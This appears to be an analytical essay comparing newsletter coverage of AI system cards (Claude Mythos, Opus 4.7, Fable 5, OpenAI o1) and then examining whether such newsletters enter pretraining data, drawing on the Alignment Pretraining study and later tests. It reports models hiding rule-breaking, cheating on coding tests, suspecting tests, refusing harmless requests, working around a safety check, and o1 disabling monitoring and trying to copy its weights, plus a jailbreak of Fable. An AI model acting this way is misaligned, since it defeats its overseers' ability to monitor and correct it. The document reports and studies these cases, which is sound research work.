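Early coverage may also rely on documents that the developer is still correcting. On the day Ford's article came out, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos instead of an older model. Two days later, it revised the Alignment Risk Update to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

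Zvi Mowshowitz took a day longer and included other people's views. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the "best-aligned" claim. Yudkowsky agreed that Mythos was probably the most "apparently-aligned" model ever, but compared it to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil-service exams, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what the tests can measure and adds no new evidence about the model.

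### Opus 4.7: three posts in three days

On 20 April, Mowshowitz went through the first six sections of the 232-page system card for Opus 4.7 in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026). The next day he covered abilities, prices and users' reactions in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). On 22 April, *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026) covered model welfare, the question of whether an AI system has experiences that matter morally and, if so, how well off it is.

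In Part 1, Mowshowitz quotes passages from the card, compares its figures with those for earlier models and gives his verdict. He reports, for example, that Opus 4.7 refused 0.28% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time unless its instructions warned against cheating, a condition he kept in his summary. He also made at least one slip, writing that Opus 4.7 was "broadly similar to Opus 4.7 on misuse", where he must have meant Opus 4.6.

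Nearly all the facts in Part 1 come from Anthropic, but Mowshowitz often draws his own conclusions. Anthropic announced that the model was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". Mowshowitz thought its remaining failures pointed to "much bigger trouble later on", and saw no progress towards alignment methods that would work for far more capable systems.

Anthropic tried to show that its summary of alignment findings was honest by asking Mythos to review it. Mythos described the summary as fair, if a little mild in places. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had asked whether the summary matched its internal findings, not whether those findings were right. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested giving Mythos deliberately distorted summaries to see whether it would object. Without a check like that, its approval is weak evidence that the summary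 is honest.

Even a long post can leave out how rare a behaviour is. Part 1 describes a session in which Mythos spent about 70 exchanges looking for ways round a safety check that was out of service. Mowshowitz stressed that this was a real task and not an artificial test ("it's just what happens on a Tuesday"), but he did not say how often it happens. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had put attempts to get round restrictions at under 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company.

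Part 2 has far more independent evidence. Its audio edition, Don't Worry About the Vase Podcast's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, lasts 58 minutes. According to its timed list of contents, other people's benchmarks and users' reactions take up more than eighteen minutes, compared with less than nine for Anthropic's sales pitch and the benchmark section of its card.

Mowshowitz reported that the model's price was unchanged, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Lech Mazur, who runs his own tests, found that it refused more than half the puzzles in a word game and did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on the rest. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction, and it named her as the author five times out of five.

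The card contained bad news too. On one test of handling very long texts, the score fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2%.

Mowshowitz also quoted about 25 users, slightly more of them pleased than not, and thought that more people than usual disliked the new model. These comments help identify faults, such as bugs in the first days after release. They can't show how common an opinion was, because Mowshowitz selected them from people who chose to comment.

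Part 3 is the longest post when read aloud, running one hour and 42 minutes on the Don't Worry About the Vase Podcast (*Opus 4.7 Part 3*). When Anthropic asked the model to rate its own circumstances, it gave them 4.5 out of 7, the highest rating of any Claude model. Anthropic described the model as "broadly settled". Mowshowitz included this assessment and Anthropic's doubts about it, then argued for nearly the opposite. He thought the model had learned to give the answers its makers approved of.

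Mowshowitz's extra evidence is weaker than in Part 2. He asked Opus 4.7 directly and it agreed with him, but he warned readers that it might be telling him what he wanted to hear. He also emphasized the model's worry, in interviews, that Anthropic might train it to give positive reports about itself. Chris Olah of Anthropic explained that the interviewer had asked about concerns for the future, and that the model had just read a draft report raising that concern. Mowshowitz included the explanation and accepted that it might account for the answer, but in the same passage he still wrote, "Opus 4.7 is basically screaming at you."

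He had held the post back for a day to discuss it with others, and admitted that an earlier draft had sounded more confident than he was.

### Fable 5: a model as a policy story

The Center for AI Safety wrote about Fable 5 mainly because the government had restricted it. Issue 75 of its newsletter, from 17 June, gives one test result, 53.3% on a very hard academic exam, against 45.7% for Opus 4.8. The lead story then covers the government's order, the jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had reportedly found, and Anthropic's objections. The next story mentions limits Anthropic built in to stop Fable from helping people develop AI models. Anthropic had planned to hide these limits from users but changed its mind after a backlash.

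The issue includes nothing from the system card on how the model behaves. According to Anthropic, Fable's sister model Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on behavioural tests. The Center told readers that Fable had abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too good at finding security flaws for general release. More importantly, it left out the card's explanation that Fable's filters detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so Fable performs about as well as the older model on those tasks. Fable's own abilities become a danger only if someone gets past the filters.

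The Center for AI Safety's first account of how easily people could get round Fable's safeguards was incomplete. It quoted Anthropic's statement of 12 June, in which the company admitted that jailbreaks were possible and said its safeguards were the most effective yet. It then argued that if people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of risk that justifies government action. But it left out Anthropic's claims, in the same statement, that the jailbreak was "narrow" and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The Center reported those claims in issue 76, on 6 July, after the government had lifted the restrictions.

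Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the jailbreak, so the Center didn't have to accept its claim. But readers of issue 75 needed to know about the claim to judge the argument. Steptoe, a law firm, described the jailbreak more precisely in a weekly column, reporting that it got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The column also reported that the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested the new safety filter. Issue 76 mentions a statement from the commerce secretary but not this test, which was the best independent evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

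Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covered what the Center had left out. He called Fable the best model available to the public, praised its comments on one of his drafts, and warned that it was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8. His post is more useful than the Center's coverage for deciding whether to use the model, but less useful for following the dispute with the government.

| | Mythos article | Opus 4.7 posts | Fable 5 issues |
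|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | One percentage, on test awareness | Dozens | Two benchmark scores |
| Misbehaviour by the model | Main subject | Covered at length | None |
| Policy | The limited release | Anthropic's own safety rules | Main subject |
| Prices | No | Yes | No |
| Users' reactions | No | About 25 people | A "backlash" against hidden limits |
| Reliance on Anthropic | Total, for the model's behaviour | Heavy in Parts 1 and 3, light in Part 2 | Heavy, alongside press reports |
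| Independent evidence | None | Outside benchmarks, users, the writer's own use | One outside benchmark, an official's statement |

### Two claims set beside the system card

Ford's article contains two claims that are easy to check, because the card has a sentence on each.

| Claim | Transformer | Anthropic | Missing from Transformer's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding misbehaviour | Mythos "knows when it's breaking the rules — and tries to hide it" (headline) | Earlier versions did this in "a few rare instances during internal testing (<0.001% of interactions)" | The rate, and that these were earlier versions |
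| Awareness of tests | Mythos "suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts" | Mythos "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts | That a suspicion may have been only a passing thought |

The headline on hiding is in the present tense and covers the whole model, but Ford is more careful in the body of the article. She says that cover-ups were "extremely rare" and seem to have occurred only in earlier versions, and that Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its tasks and had no hidden aim. She never gives the rate, which was below one in 100,000 interactions.

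The strongest word in the headline, "knows", has some support in the card. Anthropic's researchers used tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity and translate them into words. They found that patterns linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups, and Anthropic concluded that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". Nobody had prompted the model to hide anything, so Ford did not omit that kind of condition.

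Ford reports the 29% figure accurately and says that it comes from behavioural testing. But she introduces it with the claim that Mythos seems to show even more awareness of tests than Opus 4.6. She leaves out Anthropic's statement that it used a new method to get the figure and had not applied that method to earlier models, so the figure can't support her comparison.

The figure also depends on whether one counts turns or whole conversations. Anthropic's staff found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the tests, and unspoken signs in roughly 29% of conversations. As a control, they looked at 465 transcripts of staff using the model for programming, where only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed any sign of it.

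Anthropic considered 29% low enough that, with its other evidence, it believed it still understood the model reasonably well. Ford wrote that if models no longer fall for artificial tests, companies "desperately need" new ways to study them. Her concern is reasonable, and Anthropic also called realistic testing a continuing challenge. But she didn't tell readers that the company had found the same number reassuring.

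### The o1 headline of December 2024

OpenAI released its o1 model with a system card on 5 December 2024. *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* (Hashim, 2024), published the same day in the newsletter Transformer, reported on tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. According to its subheading, o1 had tried to "exfiltrate its weights", or copy itself.

In the tests, Apollo gave o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal at all costs. The model then learned from documents that the people in charge wanted something else and planned to shut it down or replace it. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in 5% of cases in one test, and tried to copy itself in 2% of cases in another. Without the instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, o1 tried to disable the monitoring less than 1% of the time and never tried to copy itself.

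Hashim's original article gave the percentages but not the instruction. *o1 tried to avoid being shut down* (Raelifin, 2024) linked to the article on LessWrong, where a commenter called 1a3orn quickly posted the missing instruction and the lower figures. On 6 December Hashim added a long explanation, said he should have included the context from the start, and apologised. Transformer's weekly issue then retold the story with the test conditions.

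He also defended the article's point. Apollo had never told o1 to escape its overseers, and he thought companies were almost certain to write instructions like the ones Apollo did give. Even if the model was only acting out a story about an evil AI, it could do real harm. But he quoted Apollo's warning that these tests measured whether the model could work out such a plan, not how likely it was to try one in normal use.

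The dispute is over whether "at all cost" is a normal thing to tell a model. Another LessWrong commenter, Matt Goldenberg, thought so, because his own instructions to AI agents are just as emphatic. His example shows that people do give agents emphatic instructions, but it was a repeated order not to do anything he hadn't asked for, which restricts the agent, whereas Apollo's instruction removed limits.

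Hashim kept the original text online with the correction above and below it, so readers can see what he changed. He also kept the headline and subheading, which are all that Transformer's archive page shows for each article. Someone browsing the archive would learn that o1 tried to copy itself but not what Apollo had told it to do.

### Can a short version be true?

The writers' best defence is that hardly anyone reads system cards. Mowshowitz skips results that match those of earlier models and tells readers he goes through them "so you, dear reader, do not have to". Another writer condensed Anthropic's documents on Mythos for *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, billed as 303 pages in 21 minutes. One reader called it one of the few articles about AI they could share with friends. People who would never open a 244-page PDF may read a short article, and if its body includes most of the qualifications,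 they will be better informed than if they had read nothing.

Critics reply that coverage turns rare test behaviour into a model's public reputation. Coverage of o1 is a good example. The Tom's Guide headline *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* makes escape sound like a habit, though o1 tried it in only a small share of extreme tests, which the article puts at 5%. Tom's Guide could have taken the story straight from OpenAI's card, so Transformer may have had no part in this.

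Others object that alarming coverage helps the developer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI promoted the model while withholding it as too dangerous. A newsletter writer who has only the system card can't tell whether such a warning is sincere, or whether the danger is as great as the company claims. Anthropic's warning had some outside support, since independent testers found that Mythos could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network that no other frontier model had completed, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of that result too.

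Lack of space does little to explain the omissions. "On rare occasions, early versions of Claude Mythos hid rule-breaking" is three words shorter than Transformer's headline and closer to the card. It is also duller, so a newsroom that wants to double its readership has a reason to prefer the published version. The 2024 headline could have mentioned the instruction with only a few more words.

Writers can fairly reply that a rare failure may still matter when many people use a model. When Anthropic automatically monitored programming sessions, it found clear cover-ups by the early versions in fewer than one in a million. At just under that rate, 100 million sessions could produce nearly 100 cover-ups. But readers can only judge that argument if they know the rate, and Anthropic had printed one in the same paragraph as the incidents that Ford described.

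## Do these newsletters reach AI training data, and could that matter?

Language models learn partly from text about AI. If much of that text describes AI systems that lie and seek power, a model told to act as an AI might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. AI-risk newsletters often describe AI this way, so their writers could in theory be adding to the problem they warn about. Whether they do depends on how much of their text developers train on and how strongly that text affects a model.

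### From a web page to a model

Pretraining data is the large body of text a model first learns from, and most of it comes from the web. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2007. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The crawler, CCBot, favours sites that many other sites link to, so the archive is neither complete nor representative, as the Mozilla Foundation (2024) pointed out.

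CCBot can reach free issues on Substack. The Center for AI Safety, for example, links to its 2026 issues from one open page on its newsletter site. CCBot doesn't receive the emails or log in, so it can collect only the free preview of a paywalled post.

Developers then extract the text from the pages and decide what to keep. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive for researchers who study it, so anyone training a chatbot has to filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens filtered from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The whole archive probably contains more than 100 trillion.

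Developers also remove duplicates. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI used 104 Common Crawl releases, up to 31 December 2024. Its researchers deleted exact copies, then grouped near-identical documents and kept the most recently crawled one in each group. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token of the remaining text. Olmo 3 could have learned from anything newsletter writers published openly in 2023 and 2024. It is harder to tell what the leading companies' models could have learned from, because the companies don't publish their training data.

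### What can keep a newsletter out?

Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Common Crawl obeys these files, but other crawlers can ignore them. In an older count by the internet company Cloudflare, only 37% of its top 10,000 domains had the file, and only 7.8% of those files barred OpenAI's crawler. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied robots.txt and other ways of keeping crawlers out, and noted that few could stop a well-funded company determined to copy a site.

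Substack writers have a simpler option, a switch labelled "Tell AI tools not to train their models on your content". Substack warns that the switch works only with tools that respect it, and that it may make a newsletter harder to find through AI search. The help page gives ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of tools that get the signal, but doesn't mention Common Crawl, where a company could get the same text without visiting Substack.

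Opting out may also come too late for old issues. In November 2025 The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their articles. Skrenta (2025), replying for Common Crawl in *Setting the Record Straight*, denied this but explained that it can't edit its archive files after publishing them. Instead, it hides the pages from its search tools and leaves them out of later crawls. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced a large open dataset, had said that Common Crawl "periodically redacts dumps", which is hard to reconcile with Skrenta's account. Either way, developers who downloaded an earlier release still have the text.

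Cross-posting can make an opt-out ineffective, because Substack's opt-out setting covers only the Substack copy. Mowshowitz publishes the same posts on Substack, WordPress and LessWrong, and the Center for AI Safety has posted its newsletter issues on the Effective Altruism Forum. If Mowshowitz turned the setting on, CCBot could still collect the other two copies unless those sites barred it, and he doesn't control LessWrong's rules. Crawlers also can't act on the terms on his About page, because he wrote them in prose.

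The copies probably add little text, because developers remove most duplicates. Each site surrounds a post with different menus and comments, so the copies will seldom match exactly, but a search for near-duplicates should catch most of them. A LessWrong copy with a long discussion underneath might differ enough to be kept as a second document.

Newsletters can also carry news from publishers that bar AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested the effect of leaving such publishers' websites out of training data. The sites that lost the most text included the BBC, the Guardian, the New York Times and Wired. Newsletter writers summarise and quote outlets like these every week, so a model trained without them could still learn some of their stories from newsletters.

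### Are newsletters in the open datasets?

At least two of these newsletters, Import AI and the ML Safety Newsletter, are in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a public collection maintained by volunteers at the information site AISafety.info. The dataset also includes selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It has 14,271 documents and is meant for answering questions about AI safety, so it is not a pretraining corpus. The volunteers warn that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk" and urge caution in training a model on it.

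The evidence that these newsletters reach general web corpora is indirect. The Washington Post built a search tool for C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that developers have often used. Willison, in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, reported that C4 contained 189,767 tokens from his own blog, or 0.0001% of the total. His blog isn't an AI-risk newsletter, but it shows that one person's website can get through the filters.

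Anyone could run a similar check on the newsletters. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy) provides statistics on the websites in 96 Common Crawl snapshots and lists of the web addresses in three training corpora, including C4. Nobody has published a search of these datasets for AI-risk newsletters. Such a search would have to include every site that carries copies of the newsletters, and a count for LessWrong would include thousands of posts that were never in a newsletter.

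### How much text is it?

Mowshowitz writes far more than the other newsletter writers. The estimate below uses 17,000 words for one weekly update, the length of his late-June issue, and an assumed 8,000 words for each of his other four posts. The audio version of his second post on Opus 4.7 lasts 58 minutes, or about 8,700 words at 150 words a minute. That makes 8,000 plausible, although posts on major releases may be longer than usual.

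17,000 + (4 × 8,000) = 49,000 words a week

49,000 × 52 ≈ 2.5 million words a year

2.5 million × 4/3 tokens per word ≈ 3.4 million tokens a year

The figures for the other three newsletters use the lengths of single issues from 2026.

| Newsletter | Words per issue | Issues a year | Tokens a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Worry About the Vase | 17,000 or 8,000 | 260 posts | 3,400,000 |
| Transformer (weekly briefing only) | 3,900 | 52 | 270,000 |
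| Import AI | 2,400 | 47 | 150,000 |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 2,300 | 24 | 74,000 |
| Total | | | 3,900,000 |

A year of all four newsletters would make up about 0.0008% of a 500-billion-token corpus, or one token in 130,000. In the 15 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues kept, it would be about 0.00003%. These figures assume that every issue gets through the crawl and the filters exactly once, and they leave out other newsletters and earlier years. But the estimate would have to be more than a thousand times too low for newsletters to reach 1% of the smaller corpus, which is roughly the share of text about AI that researchers added in the main experiment on self-fulfilling misalignment.

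### The Alignment Pretraining study

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of whether text about AI affects how models behave. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each full training run cost about $35,000. The models learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage called midtraining. They differed mainly in what this text contained about AI.

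The researchers trained the first model on ordinary data. For the second, they used a word list to filter out text about AI. Some words, such as "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and "Skynet", were enough to remove a document. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents.

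For the third and fourth models, they left the ordinary data alone and added about 1% new text. Other AI models wrote this text as news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on. Each document described an AI facing a difficult choice. The AI misbehaved in the third model's documents and behaved well in the fourth's, often after considering the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question asks the model to design its own successor, which it can make either follow its developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own goals, the misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The added documents were based only on the first group, so the textbook questions show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the documents.

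| Training data | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to have made the model somewhat worse, and examples of good behaviour made it much better. Examples of bad behaviour had a smaller effect, raising the rate by six percentage points on the questions they were based on and leaving it unchanged on the textbook questions.

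The last column gives the results after post-training, in which developers turn a model into an assistant using example conversations and comparisons of better and worse answers. All four models got the same post-training and were tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with added examples of misbehaviour then did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may learn more easily to avoid it.

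The timing of the added documents also mattered. When the researchers added documents about misbehaving AI only in the last 1% of training, the model gave the misaligned answer 74% of the time before post-training and 43% afterwards. The 43% is well above the ordinary model's 34%, though the researchers had used only about a tenth as much added text. Developers usually train on general web text earlier, so newsletters would mostly reach a model at a stage when the added documents had less lasting effect.

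The findings also changed between versions of *Alignment Pretraining*. In the first, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, the researchers added documents only during midtraining. After post-training, and without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of misbehaviour chose the misaligned answer 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. They also found that further training on harmless tasks pushed models back towards their earlier behaviour. In February 2026, the researchers used about six times as much further training and found no such reversal.

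The researchers acknowledge that their models were small, that two-option questions are a crude test, and that they didn't use the reinforcement learning now common at the leading companies. They also trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

One of their comparisons suggests that other parts of training matter more than AI discussion. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave the misaligned answer 15% of the time, compared with 35% for their ordinary model. Olmo 3's web data included two more years of discussion about AI, from after ChatGPT's release. Olmo 3 also had more training of every kind, so the comparison doesn't show that the discussion was harmless. But the discussion didn't prevent a much better result.

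### Later tests and criticism

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that reused Tice and colleagues' documents on a much more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training.

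On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two that had received documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. One possible reason is that any text about alignment, good or bad, makes the subject more prominent in a model. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that could be solved only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI cautioned that 340 million tokens may not have been enough and that other kinds of documents might work better.

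Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked how easily later training can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages, then trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when another ship is cheaper.

The researchers next trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When they later tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of those examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still praised the charter about as much as before. Baines and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough public evidence that the method can solve the hard problems in alignment, although they may not have copied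 the companies' methods exactly. Their result suggests that what a model has learned from web text may not last if later training conflicts with it.

Commenters on LessWrong also objected to the first version of the study. One, Fabien, suspected that much of the improvement came from how closely the added documents matched the test questions. Stories about good AI characters worked far less well, which fits his suspicion, although the researchers thought this was because the stories contained fewer direct descriptions of AI behaviour. Another commenter argued that the real danger is a capable system that treats taking power as useful for any goal, whatever text it was trained on. Training it on good examples might then hide the early warning signs without removing the danger.

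### What the results mean for newsletters

Tice and colleagues didn't test newsletters separately, and their data contained very few of them. *DataComp-LM* describes the source of their web text, a dataset built from Common Crawl releases of 2013 to 2022. The AI Safety Newsletter, Transformer and Mowshowitz's weekly AI updates all began after that. Older newsletters such as Import AI could have been in the data, and midtraining included another dataset whose dates are unclear. But the 14-point improvement from filtering must have come mostly from removing other kinds of text.

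The filter also removed much more than warnings about AI. Tice and colleagues' appendix includes examples of the removed documents, among them an article about a robot that finds land mines and a podcast transcript with an advertisement for a networking course. The filter would also have removed any post that mentioned OpenAI, whatever its writer thought about the risk of extinction. Across both stages of training, it removed about 50 billion tokens. A year of the four newsletters would make up about one in 13,000 of those tokens.

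Tice and colleagues raise the possibility that a fixed number of documents could influence a model however large its training data is. They cite work on poisoning attacks, which found that attackers need to plant about the same number of bad documents to affect small and large models. But an attacker can teach a model something that no other document contradicts, while newsletters about AI appear alongside billions of tokens of news, fiction and research on the same subject.

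Newsletters may have more influence through people who reuse their ideas. Claude wrote the test questions partly from 33 posts on Redwood Research's blog and from AI 2027, the scenario by the AI Futures Project. Both groups publish newsletters. The researchers then used the questions to produce the millions of added synthetic documents, and OpenAI trained a larger model on some of those documents.

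None of this is a good reason for newsletter writers to stop describing AI misbehaviour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said they didn't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. Models without that knowledge would be worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers on the risks. The commenter Jozdien added that a model needs such text to understand which actions people consider bad. The study gives more support to adding good examples. The researchers paid about $500 for a billion tokens of synthetic documents. At that price, as much text as all four newsletters publish in a year would cost about two dollars.
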